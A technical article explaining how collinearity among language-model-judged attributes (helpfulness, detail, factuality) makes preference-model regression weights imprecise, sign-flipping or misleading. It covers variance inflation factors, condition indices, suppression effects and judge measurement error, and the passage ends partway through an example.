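# Collinearity among language-model-scored response attributes in preference models

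## How attribute scores become a preference model

A preference model predicts which of two responses to the same prompt people will prefer. Developers of AI assistants train one on recorded human choices, then use it in place of human raters to tune the assistant towards responses that the model rates highly. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most preference models are large neural networks that give each response a single score, and the score alone doesn't show why the response received it.

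A smaller group of preference models works in steps that people can inspect. A language model, the judge, first scores each response on named attributes such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence or detail. A simple regression then combines the scores into a weighted sum, with one weight per attribute. The scores tend to rise and fall together, and when they do, the data may not be enough to determine which attribute accounts for people's preferences. Whether a fitted weight reflects how much people value an attribute depends on how the weights are fitted.

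### Preference data

Each record in a pairwise preference dataset holds a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. Usually a person writes the prompt, language models write the responses and a human annotator supplies the label. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a dataset can measure a preference only for qualities that differ within the pairs. If the two responses in every pair share an outlook, whether secular or traditional, the labels cannot show which outlook the annotators prefer.

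Annotators can also rate one response at a time, say from 1 to 5, or compare two on a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on comparisons and reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected".

### Scoring one attribute

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give the simplest version of this method in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They sampled 20,000 single-turn records each from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts with replies. They picked 13 attributes by hand, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and enough-detail, and added response length as a fourteenth.

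The judge (GPT-3.5 in one version, the much smaller Flan-T5-XL in another) receives the conversation and a question about one attribute. For factuality, it must rate whether the reply is factually correct on a scale from 1 (egregiously incorrect) to 10 (fully correct), and return only the number. Each attribute is scored separately for each response, so a pair takes 26 calls. Go and colleagues always take the judge's most probable answer, so the scores have no random variation.

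Some of the attributes are named for flaws, such as biased, repetitive and too-long. Go and colleagues reversed these scales, so that 10 means "not biased at all" or "not too long". Because a higher score is always better, a negative weight in their model needs explaining.

Other researchers skip the separate scores and have the judge compare the two responses directly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs on 23 features, each coded −1, 0 or +1. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) uses 21 judges, 50,013 pairs and 87 attributes. Each judge is asked about each attribute in a separate call, then asked again with the responses in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million calls. If the judge does not pick the same response both times, the attribute counts as zero for that pair. Each *JudgeProfile*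 comparison records which response has *more* of a quality, not which is better, so a negative weight on verbosity would not be surprising.

### From scores to a probability

The ten-point scores need a common unit before anyone can add them. Go and colleagues standardise each attribute: they subtract its average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average. Next they subtract the second response's score from the first's, attribute by attribute. (The averages cancel in this step, so for a comparison only the division matters.) The resulting score differences go into a logistic regression:

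P(y1 preferred) = σ(Σ λ_c (r_c(y1) − r_c(y2)))

Here y1 and y2 are the two responses, and P(y1 preferred) is the probability that people choose y1. The letter c stands for an attribute, r_c(y) is the standardised score of response y on that attribute, given the prompt, and λ_c is the attribute's coefficient, or weight. The symbol Σ means a sum over all the attributes, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive sums give probabilities close to 1.

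Fitting the model means choosing the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. Go and colleagues also penalise large coefficients. They choose the type and strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on four fifths of the training data and testing it on the remaining fifth.

The formula is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which a response's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two responses' overall scores. In an ordinary preference model, a neural network produces the overall score. The one Go and colleagues use for comparison has about three billion parameters, whereas their attribute version needs 14 coefficients after the judge has scored the attributes. Their formula has no constant term, so swapping the two responses swaps the probabilities. Cao and colleagues include a constant, which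 can absorb a general preference for the response labelled A.

### A worked pair

One published example uses the question "What things can I create with java programming?" Response 1 is a sentence explaining that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. Response 2 is the single word "Robots". Go and colleagues print GPT-3.5's standardised scores on five attributes and list the weights for HH-RLHF separately. The last column shows each difference in score multiplied by its weight.

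| Attribute | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Considers context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to 0.928, and σ(0.928) is about 0.72, so based on these five attributes, the model gives Response 1 about a 72% chance of being preferred. Go and colleagues do not report which response people preferred.

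The calculation leaves out the other nine attributes because their scores for this pair are unpublished. The probability would rise to 0.79 if Response 1 led by one standard deviation on all nine, and fall to 0.63 if it trailed by that much.

Helpfulness has the largest weight per standard deviation of the fourteen attributes, but factuality contributes more than twice as much here because the gap in factuality scores is so wide. The standardised values are evenly spaced, evidently because the original scores were on a ten-point scale, and the spacing implies original gaps of two points on helpfulness, eight on factuality and five on context. Five points on context make a slightly larger standardised difference than eight on factuality because context scores vary less across the training data.

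### What a coefficient means

A coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the score difference on its attribute grows by one unit and the differences on the model's other attributes stay fixed. The odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. If two responses tie on everything except helpfulness, where the first leads by one standard deviation, a helpfulness coefficient of 0.246 gives the first response odds of e^0.246, about 1.28 to 1, or a 56% chance of winning.

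People understandably read this as a statement of values, because we also imagine everything else held fixed when we ask whether somebody cares about detail for its own sake. Go and colleagues write that the coefficient indicates the "importance" of a feature for predicting human judgements. Sharma and colleagues conclude from their weights that, all else equal, responses in human preference data are more likely to be preferred if they match the user's views, and also if they are truthful. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) describes the same habit in peer review and hotel ratings, where analysts compare regression weights to learn which criterion affects the overall score most.

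Sharma and colleagues used 23 features to predict held-out human choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Such accuracy encourages people to interpret the individual weights, but it is only evidence for the weighted sum as a whole. When attributes overlap, quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same sum.

"All else equal" is also an overstatement, because a regression holds fixed only the variables in the model. Movva and colleagues, for instance, estimate one feature at a time and control only for the difference in word count, so each feature's coefficient also reflects any other qualities that tend to accompany it. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure their features cause anyone's choices. The linear form is also an assumption. Kitch and Shah cite a study of views on kidney allocation in which 10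 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and they prove that, with such preferences and an unbalanced sample, a linear fit can rank the less important of two criteria first.

### Whose preferences the coefficients describe

The labels decide whom the coefficients describe. Go and colleagues fit theirs to human choices, and the judge supplies only the attribute scores. Strictly, then, the coefficient on factuality tells us how human choices follow *GPT-3.5's opinion* of factuality. If that opinion is poor, the coefficient could be small even though people care a great deal about facts. (With Flan-T5-XL as the judge, the same conversations yield a noticeably different set of weights.)

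Cao and colleagues first fit the formula to each judge's own overall verdicts. They note that the resulting weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. They then keep the attribute judgements unchanged and refit the weights to each dataset's reference labels, a mixture of human choices, AI preferences and benchmark answers. For four judges, they report cosine similarities between the two sets of weights of 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 would mean the weights were in identical proportions.

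The same attribute can even have a positive weight for language-model judges and a negative one for people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected verdicts from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on pairs with human labels. They found features by automatically searching for recurring differences between responses rather than using a judge's scores, but they also estimated effects by logistic regression. All three models were more likely to prefer a response if it focused on concrete structures and measurable processes rather than flexibility and uncertainty, while people were less likely to prefer it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adds that human annotators reward creative and engaging responses more than language-model judges do. Weights fitted to a judge's verdicts are therefore poor evidence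 about people's preferences unless someone has checked that the judge agrees with people.

### Correlation and collinearity

The options in a real choice differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice is equally consistent with a preference for small classes and a preference for names earlier in the alphabet, though we assume that class size played a part and the alphabet didn't. To separate two attributes, a regression needs pairs in which each response leads on one of them. The Java pair doesn't help, because Response 1 leads on four of the five attributes and ties on the fifth. In the two dialogues printed beside it, one response also leads or ties on all five.

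Correlation measures how much two attributes' scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Go and colleagues wanted attributes diverse enough to cover what people prefer, without too much overlap. On HH-RLHF, they found that most of the correlations were positive and put this down to attributes that address similar things.

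Attributes are collinear when a linear formula predicts one of them closely from the others taken together, which can happen even if no two are very highly correlated. Suppose that three attributes are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a fourth, overall quality, is exactly their sum. Its correlation with each of the three is only 0.58, yet the three together predict it perfectly. Pairwise correlations can therefore be moderate even when collinearity is complete, which is one reason statisticians also use the variance inflation factor, which takes all the other attributes into account.

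Only score differences enter the regression, so the correlations that matter are those between differences, not raw scores. The two can differ because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. If each score is treated as the sum of a part from the prompt (an easy question raises the score of any answer) and a part from the response, subtraction removes the prompt's part. If the two responses were instead drawn independently from one large pool, the correlations would be the same for differences and raw scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that the covariances of the differences would then be twice those of the raw scores, and doubling every covariance leaves the correlations unchanged.

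Taking differences between responses can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose half the variance of two attributes comes from the prompt and half from the response. If the prompt parts correlate perfectly and the response parts correlate at 0.2, the raw scores correlate at 0.6 and the differences at 0.2. If the prompt parts are unrelated and the response parts correlate at 0.9, the raw scores correlate at 0.45, but the differences used in the regression correlate at 0.9. The correlation also depends on how pairs are chosen. Lambert describes UltraFeedback as pairing highly rated responses with poorly rated ones. In such pairs, one response will often score higher on nearly every attribute, which should increase the correlations between differences.

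## Why overlapping scores make coefficients imprecise

If helpfulness and detail nearly always favour the same response by similar amounts, only a few pairs can separate their effects, and both weights depend on those pairs. A second sample of the same size could then give quite different weights.

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a variance, which describes how widely estimates of a coefficient would vary if the model were fitted to many samples. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and an estimate usually falls within about two standard errors of the true value.

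### The variance formula

The algebra is easiest in ordinary linear regression, where the outcome is a number (say, how strongly an annotator prefers the first response) rather than a choice. For n pairs and a single attribute, let x_i be the score difference in pair i and y_i the outcome, each with its mean subtracted. Suppose that y_i = βx_i + ε_i, where β is the true coefficient and the ε_i are independent random errors with variance σ².

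The least-squares estimate, which makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible, is b = Σx_i y_i / Σx_i². Substituting for y_i gives

b = β + Σx_i ε_i / Σx_i²

The last term is the estimation error. Because the ε_i are independent, its numerator has variance σ²Σx_i². Dividing this by the square of Σx_i² gives the variance of b, σ²/Σx_i². The attribute's sample variance s² is Σx_i²/(n − 1), so the variance of b equals σ²/((n − 1)s²). The estimate is more precise with more pairs, more widely spread scores or less noise in the outcome.

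With several attributes, regressing attribute j on all the others gives residuals e_ij, the part of each score difference that the others cannot predict. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient b_j from the full regression equals the slope from regressing the outcome on these residuals alone. The one-attribute formula therefore applies again, and the variance of b_j is σ²/Σe_ij².

R_j² is the share of the attribute's variation that the other attributes predict. The residuals keep the remaining share, so Σe_ij² = (1 − R_j²)(n − 1)s_j², and

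Var(b_j) = σ²/((n − 1)s_j²) × 1/(1 − R_j²)

The last factor is the variance inflation factor (VIF). It is 1 when the other attributes explain none of the attribute's variation, and it grows without limit as R_j² approaches 1. *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) derives the same formula with matrices. The attribute's tolerance is 1 − R_j², the proportion of its variation that it doesn't share with the other attributes.

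With only two attributes, R_j² is the square of their correlation r, and both attributes have the same VIF.

| Correlation r | Tolerance | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 10.3 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 50.3 | 7.09 |

The last column is the square root of the VIF. *Generalized Collinearity Diagnostics* (Fox and Monette, 1992) notes that the width of a confidence interval is proportional to this root. A correlation of 0.5 widens the interval by only 15%, but raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles the interval's width.

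The derivation assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the errors are unrelated to the scores. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops those assumptions. If the scores also change from sample to sample, the variance gains a term that is either zero or positive, so the scatter in real data may be larger than the formula implies.

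### A well-measured sum and a badly measured difference

Collinearity does not make everything about the weights uncertain. Take two standardised attributes with correlation r and rearrange their weighted sum:

b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(b₁ − b₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The new variables x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated, so the one-attribute formula holds for each. Their variances are 2(1 + r) and 2(1 − r). Treating n − 1 as n, and multiplying by four to remove the halves, gives

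Var(b₁ + b₂) = 2σ²/(n(1 + r))

Var(b₁ − b₂) = 2σ²/(n(1 − r))

At r = 0.95, the variance of the difference between the two coefficient estimates is 39 times that of their sum. If the attributes were uncorrelated, both variances would be 2σ²/n. Overlap therefore nearly halves the variance of the sum and makes that of the difference 20 times larger. The two estimates have a correlation of −r, so a sample that yields too high a coefficient for helpfulness will usually yield too low a coefficient for detail.

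One fitted model might give helpfulness and detail weights of 0.25 each, while another gives them 0.40 and 0.10. If the two scores correlate at r = 0.95, the models' predictions typically differ by only 0.047 in log-odds, or about one percentage point for a close pair, so the data provide very little evidence for choosing between them. Yet a reader would take the second model to mean that people care four times as much about helpfulness as about detail.

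Sharma, Liu and colleagues call such changes in the weights "soft modes", borrowing a term for movements of a physical system that require little energy. One of their examples is a linear model that uses 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. When they refitted the model on repeated samples of 810 materials, many weights varied by at least their average size, although the predictions were good. A feature with a VIF of about 10,000 had one of the largest weights.

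### What pairwise correlations miss

If an overall-quality score were the exact sum of three uncorrelated attributes, it would correlate only moderately with each one, but its variance inflation factor (VIF) would be infinite. Adding a little noise to the score would make the VIF finite and show how much the overlap reduces the precision of the score's coefficient.

Suppose three attributes are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. A fourth, helpfulness, is their sum divided by √3, which also has variance 1, plus independent noise of variance 0.05. Helpfulness then has a correlation of (1/√3)/√1.05, or about 0.56, with each of the three. If a model included only two attributes, correlated at 0.56, each would have a VIF of only 1.5.

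Together, though, the three attributes predict all of helpfulness except the noise. The R² is 1/1.05, or 0.952, so helpfulness has a VIF of 21, and the standard error of its coefficient is 4.6 times as large as it would be without the overlap. Each of the other three attributes has a VIF of 7.7, because helpfulness and the remaining two nearly determine it.

The problem can be even harder to detect from pairwise correlations when there are more attributes. If helpfulness summarised thirteen uncorrelated attributes in the same way, its correlation with each would be only 0.27, but its VIF would still be 21.

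Calories are similarly close to a fixed weighted sum of protein, carbohydrate, fat and alcohol. In *Collinearity diagnostics in generalized linear models fitted with survey data*, Liao and Valliant (2025) used all five, along with other variables, to predict obesity among 6,682 American adults. When they treated the data as a simple random sample, calories had a VIF of 2,141.

### Finding which attributes overlap

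A high VIF shows that an attribute overlaps with others, but not which ones. In 1980, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed a method for finding them. It replaces the attributes with an equal number of uncorrelated combinations, the principal components, and checks whether any has almost no variance, which indicates a near-exact linear relationship among the attributes.

The condition index of component k is √(λ₁/λ_k), where λ_k is the variance of component k and λ₁ is the largest variance of any component. With two attributes, this is √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), the ratio of the standard error of the difference to that of the sum. *Collinearity Diagnostics in gretl* (Adkins, Waters and Hill, 2015) repeats Belsley, Kuh and Welsch's guidelines that an index below 10 indicates a weak dependency, 10 to 30 a moderately strong one and above 30 a strong one.

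The next step is to find out whose coefficients suffer. Each VIF is a sum of contributions, one per component:

VIF_j = Σ v_jk²/λ_k

where v_jk is the weight of attribute j in component k. Dividing each contribution by the total gives the variance-decomposition proportions. If a component with a high condition index accounts for more than half the variance of two or more coefficients, those attributes are probably involved in the same near-dependency.

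For the invented helpfulness score, the smallest component has variance 0.024. It accounts for 99% of the variance of the helpfulness coefficient and 90% of the variance of each of the other three coefficients, so the method correctly identifies all four attributes as involved in the collinearity. But the component's condition index is only 9.1, which counts as weak under the guidelines, while helpfulness has a VIF of 21, so the usual cut-offs for the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

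Friendly and Kwan (2009), in *Where's Waldo?*, apply the method to a regression of cars' fuel economy on six other measurements. Of these, weight, engine size, horsepower and number of cylinders have VIFs between 9.7 and 20.2. Of the two components with the highest condition indices, 11.0 and 8.4, one accounts for most of the variance of the coefficients on engine size and cylinders, and the other for most of the variance of those on weight and horsepower.

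Sometimes the division of weight within such a cluster doesn't matter, and the question is whether the cluster as a whole can be told apart from everything else. Fox and Monette's generalised VIF is designed for groups of coefficients. It compares the joint confidence region for the group, the set of weight combinations compatible with the data, with the region there would have been if the group were uncorrelated with the other attributes. The generalised VIF is the square of the ratio between the two volumes:

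GVIF = det(R₁₁) × det(R₂₂) / det(R)

R₁₁ is the correlation matrix of the attributes in the group, R₂₂ is that of the remaining attributes, and R is that of all the attributes. The determinant (det) of a correlation matrix is 1 if no two attributes are correlated and 0 if some attribute is an exact linear function of the others.

Suppose helpfulness and detail correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.3 with factuality. Helpfulness and detail each have an ordinary VIF of 10.3, but their generalised VIF as a group is only 1.10. The data can separate their joint contribution from that of factuality, but provide little information about how to divide it between them. To compare groups of different sizes, Fox and Monette raise the generalised VIF to the power 1/(2p), where p is the number of coefficients in the group.

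### When the outcome is a choice

Preference models usually predict a choice, so they use logistic regression, in which some pairs carry more information than others. If the model gives the first response a probability p_i of winning, the choice has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and this is also the pair's weight in the calculation. The weight is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. In large samples,

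Var(b_j) ≈ 1/Σp_i(1 − p_i)x_ij² × 1/(1 − R_j²)

where R_j² now comes from a regression that uses the same weights. The formula is for a model without a constant, like the one Go and colleagues fitted, so it measures x_ij from zero. Liao and Valliant derive this kind of VIF and warn that the ordinary 1/(1 − R_j²) is not an accurate measure of variance inflation in logistic regression.

The correction may be small. Liao and Valliant show that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest limits how far weighting can move the largest condition index. If every fitted probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the weights run from 0.16 to 0.25, and the index can change by a factor of at most 1.25. With probabilities as extreme as 0.99, the factor could be as much as 5. In a preference model with positive weights, the correction will often lower the VIF, because the pairs that count least are those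 in which one response leads on nearly everything, and those pairs make the attributes look most alike.

The ordinary VIF depends only on the score differences, so a developer can calculate it before collecting any preference labels. When Cao and colleagues fitted the same attribute judgements first to a judge's verdicts and then to reference labels, the weights changed, but the ordinary VIFs could not have changed. The logistic version also depends on the labels, through the fitted probabilities. Neither version measures how well an attribute predicts preferences or whether its coefficient is right.

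Standard software can also report misleading VIFs when a model has no constant. R Documentation's *Variance Inflation Factors*, the manual page for a widely used function, warns that VIFs for such models are "generally not sensible". They can mislead because a variable whose values all lie far from zero overlaps heavily with a constant. In a smaller version of Liao and Valliant's obesity model, age has a VIF of 13.9 if the calculation ignores the constant and 1.0 if it accounts for it.

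Score differences are a special case because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the sign of every score difference in the pair, which changes the averages but not the squares and products. For a pairwise model without a constant, it therefore makes sense to measure R_j² from zero rather than from the mean, so that the VIF does not depend on the order. If the order is random, the average differences will be close to zero and the choice will hardly matter.

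### Thresholds and sample size

Many textbooks treat a VIF above 10 as a sign of serious collinearity, and some treat a VIF above 5 as a cause for concern. With two attributes, these thresholds correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.89. O'Brien traces several versions of the rule. One textbook calls a tolerance below 0.2 (a VIF above 5) a cause for concern and one below 0.1 almost certainly a serious problem, while a software manual mentions that some analysts use a VIF threshold of 30.

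O'Brien objects to using any of these numbers mechanically, because the VIF is only one factor in the variance and the others can outweigh it. The variance formula multiplies n − 1 by 1 − R_j², so a VIF of 10 reduces precision about as much as a tenfold cut in sample size. A coefficient estimated from 20,000 pairs is then about as precise as it would be with 2,000 pairs and no overlap between attributes.

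With enough pairs, a coefficient may be precise enough despite a high variance inflation factor (VIF). If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, most contests are close and the model has no penalty, then 20,000 pairs and a VIF of 10 give a standard error of about 0.045. The helpfulness weight of 0.246 that Go and colleagues report would then have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.16 to 0.33. With 2,000 pairs and the same VIF, the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.52, so the weight's sign would be uncertain.

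Showing which of two similar weights is larger takes far more data than showing that both are positive. Go and colleagues' weight for detail is 0.235, just 0.011 below the one for helpfulness. Under the same assumptions, and considering only these two attributes, making that gap twice its standard error would take about 260,000 pairs if the scores were uncorrelated and about 5.3 million if they correlated at 0.95.

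The same reasoning helps in planning a study. Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen (1998), in *A simple method of sample size calculation for linear and logistic regression*, calculate the number of observations a logistic regression would need with one predictor, then multiply it by the VIF to account for the other predictors. The result is approximate and assumes independent observations, so ten pairs built from the same prompt may add much less information than ten pairs from different prompts.

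O'Brien quotes an econometrics textbook that says more data don't help with collinearity if they are simply "more of the same". He agrees that such data don't change the VIF, but they still reduce the variance of the coefficient estimates unless the collinearity is perfect. The economist Arthur Goldberger made a similar point by coining the mock-technical word "micronumerosity" for small samples. He thought textbooks neglected the problem of small samples because it had no impressive name.

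O'Brien's examples are too optimistic for preference models. He compares a regression that has 100 cases and a VIF of 1.25 with one that has 1,585 cases and a VIF of 40. The coefficient is 3.0 standard errors from zero in the smaller regression and 7.35 in the larger. But he also supposes that the larger regression explains 95% of the variation in the outcome, and the smaller only 40%. If both explained 40%, the 7.35 would drop to about 2.1. A better fit doesn't improve precision this way in logistic regression, because confident predictions push p_i(1 − p_i) towards zero, and each pair then carries less information. The main protection against collinearity in a preference model is therefore a large number of pairs.

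Still, his basic advice to look at the standard error holds, because the standard error already includes the effect of collinearity. If the confidence interval is narrow enough for the purpose, a high VIF is no reason to discard the result. In Friendly and Kwan's car data, weight has a VIF of 10.9, but its coefficient is ten standard errors from zero. Engine size has a VIF of 20.2 and a coefficient only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so collinearity may well have hidden a real effect of engine size.

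A low VIF can also mislead. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (Kalnins and Praitis Hill, 2023) shows that leaving out a relevant variable lowers the VIFs of the remaining variables and can also bias their coefficients and produce false positives. In the invented example, dropping helpfulness would cut the other three VIFs from 7.7 to 1. If people value helpfulness beyond the other three attributes, the coefficients on those three would then absorb part of its effect. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's argument to such misspecified models.

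The variance formula describes only how estimates scatter around the value they would approach with unlimited data. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2026), Sharma, Liu and colleagues note that closely related features can still receive weights of opposite signs even when large samples suppress this scatter.

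## How signs flip and credit is divided

With enough pairs, the estimate of a coefficient settles at a fixed value. That value can still be a poor guide to what people care about, because it depends on the correlations between attributes, how accurately the judge scores each one, and the type and strength of any penalty in the model.

### When a coefficient turns negative

Take two attributes, detail (1) and helpfulness (2), and a numerical outcome y, how strongly annotators prefer the first response. Standardise all three. Let r1y and r2y be the attributes' correlations with the outcome, and r12 their correlation with each other. Least squares leaves prediction errors that are uncorrelated with both attributes, which gives two equations:

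r1y = β1 + r12·β2

r2y = β2 + r12·β1

Detail's correlation with the outcome is therefore its own coefficient plus a part that comes from its overlap with helpfulness. Solving for β1 gives

β1 = (r1y − r12·r2y)/(1 − r12²)

The denominator is positive, so β1 has the same sign as the numerator. If both attributes correlate positively with the outcome, β1 is negative whenever r12 is greater than r1y/r2y. Nickerson and Brown (2019) call this negative suppression in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*.

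Suppose detail correlates with the outcome at 0.65 and helpfulness at 0.80. Detail's coefficient turns negative once the two attributes correlate above 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81.

| Correlation between attributes | Weight on detail | Weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | −0.37 | 1.13 |
| 0.95 | −1.13 | 1.87 |

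Detail's 0.85 correlation with helpfulness would by itself give it a correlation of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 with the outcome. The actual correlation is 0.65, and detail's negative weight accounts for the difference.

The coefficient of −0.11 isn't a mistake, even though annotators tend to prefer the more detailed response across all pairs. It measures their preference among pairs with the same gap in helpfulness, where they tend to like the more detailed response slightly less, perhaps because the extra detail is padding.

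The same reversal occurs with yes-or-no outcomes, where it is called Simpson's paradox. In a medical example from Nickerson and Brown, a keyhole operation for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of patients overall and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons used it more often for large stones, which are harder to treat.

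In that example, the comparison within each stone size is more useful, but the choice is sometimes harder. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated 1,000 men whose adult blood pressure correlated at 0.11 with birth weight and at 0.50 with adult weight. The two weights correlated at 0.52. The formula then gives birth weight a coefficient of −0.21 when adult weight is held fixed. But if heavier babies have higher blood pressure because they become heavier adults, holding adult weight fixed removes the effect a researcher wants to measure. The same problem arises with helpfulness in a preference model. If detail is part of what makes a response helpful, a coefficient for detail that holds helpfulness fixed leaves out much of the reason people like detail.

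Flips also become easier as attributes are added. Suppose detail correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, another attribute correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, and the two attributes correlate at 0.7 with each other. Detail's coefficient is then 0.16. With four such attributes alongside detail, all correlated at 0.7 with detail and with one another, it drops to −0.11, although no pairwise correlation has changed.

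Suppression can also change a weight's size without reversing a correlation. In one of Nickerson and Brown's examples, the first attribute has no correlation with the outcome, the second has a correlation of 0.44 with it, and the two attributes correlate at 0.60. The regression gives the first a weight of −0.41 and the second a weight of 0.69. Tu and colleagues explain that the first attribute seems useless but improves the prediction because subtracting it removes some of the irrelevant variation in the second.

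### Flips that more data cannot remove

Sampling noise can also produce a negative weight when the population value is small and positive. If detail's correlation with the outcome were 0.71 instead of 0.65, with the other two correlations still at 0.80 and 0.85, its population coefficient would be +0.11. By the variance formula, about 17% of samples of 100 pairs would still give detail a negative weight, compared with about 0.1% of samples of 1,000 pairs.

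When the correlation is 0.65 and the population coefficient is −0.11, the same percentages of samples get the sign wrong, but the error is now a positive weight, which appears in 17% of the small samples and almost none of the large ones. More data therefore removes sign flips caused by noise but makes those caused by suppression appear more consistently.

The superconductor study by Sharma, Liu and colleagues shows this in real data. When they enlarged the samples from 810 materials to 16,200, the average weights barely changed, but their scatter shrank substantially. At the larger size, the model explained about 74% of the variation in critical temperature in both the training and test data. Yet similar features still had weights of opposite sign, such as the mean and geometric mean of the constituent elements' atomic mass, which are strongly correlated with each other and correlate with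 critical temperature in the same direction.

Adding and subtracting the two equations for r1y and r2y shows why:

β2 + β1 = (r2y + r1y)/(1 + r12)

β2 − β1 = (r2y − r1y)/(1 − r12)

When r12 is close to 1, the second line divides by a very small number. At r12 = 0.85, the gap of 0.15 between the two correlations with the outcome becomes a gap of 1.0 between the weights, and at r12 = 0.95 it becomes 3.0.

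When many features are similar, the signs of their weights can alternate down the whole list. Sharma, Liu and colleagues used 276 measures of how particles are arranged in a simulated glass-forming liquid to predict how far each particle would move. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the true values, and the error bars on the largest weights were small, but the weights often jumped between positive and negative from one measure to the next, nearly identical one. Least squares most magnifies the combinations of features that vary least, which are those that add one feature and subtract its neighbour.

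The physicists regard such patterns as uninterpretable because similar quantities should have similar effects. That is a judgement from physics. Nobody knows the true weights in these datasets, and a small difference between two similar features can matter. For example, annotators may dislike detail that adds nothing to helpfulness. A stable negative weight could reflect that dislike or errors in the judge's scores.

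### How judge error divides credit

Suppose the judge's scores for helpfulness and usefulness are both noisy readings of one quality, q, and people care only about q. The scores are x₁ = q + e₁ and x₂ = q + e₂, where the errors are independent of each other and of everything else and have variances v₁ and v₂. Let d be the prediction error of a regression with weights b₁ and b₂. Least squares makes d uncorrelated with x₁, and e₁ enters d only through the term −b₁x₁, so

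cov(d, x₁) = cov(d, q) − b₁v₁ = 0

The same argument for x₂ gives cov(d, q) = b₂v₂. Therefore b₁v₁ = b₂v₂, and each weight is inversely proportional to the error variance.

If q has variance 1 and the error variances are 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for usefulness, the weights are 0.70 and 0.23 times the true effect of q, a ratio of 3 to 1. (Standardising the scores changes this to about 2.8 to 1.) The ratio reflects only the judge's precision, so it doesn't show that people value helpfulness three times as much as usefulness. If a new judge cut the error variance for usefulness to 0.05, usefulness would get twice the weight of helpfulness, with no change in anyone's preferences. Differences in precision may be one reason Go and colleagues obtained different weights from two judges on the same conversations.

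The combined weight is much more informative than its split between the two scores. Here the two weights add up to 93% of the true effect, more than either score would receive alone. Lubotsky and Wittenberg (2001), in *Interpretation of Regressions with Multiple Proxies*, give a way to recover the effect of one unobserved variable after putting all its proxies into the same regression. In large samples, this method does better than any index built from the proxies beforehand.

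The 1/variance rule fails if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both scores. If the errors have covariance c, the weights are in the ratio (v₂ − c) to (v₁ − c). With c = 0.12 and the original variances, that is 9 to −1. Usefulness has a negative weight even though its score measures something people like, because subtracting a little of that score removes some of the shared error from the more accurate helpfulness score.

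### Controlling for a badly measured attribute

Judge error can also give credit to a quality that people don't care about. Suppose people care about correctness and have no separate interest in detail. True correctness correlates at 0.8 with the outcome and at 0.85 with detail. The judge scores detail perfectly, but its correctness score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the score's variance comes from true correctness and the rest from error.

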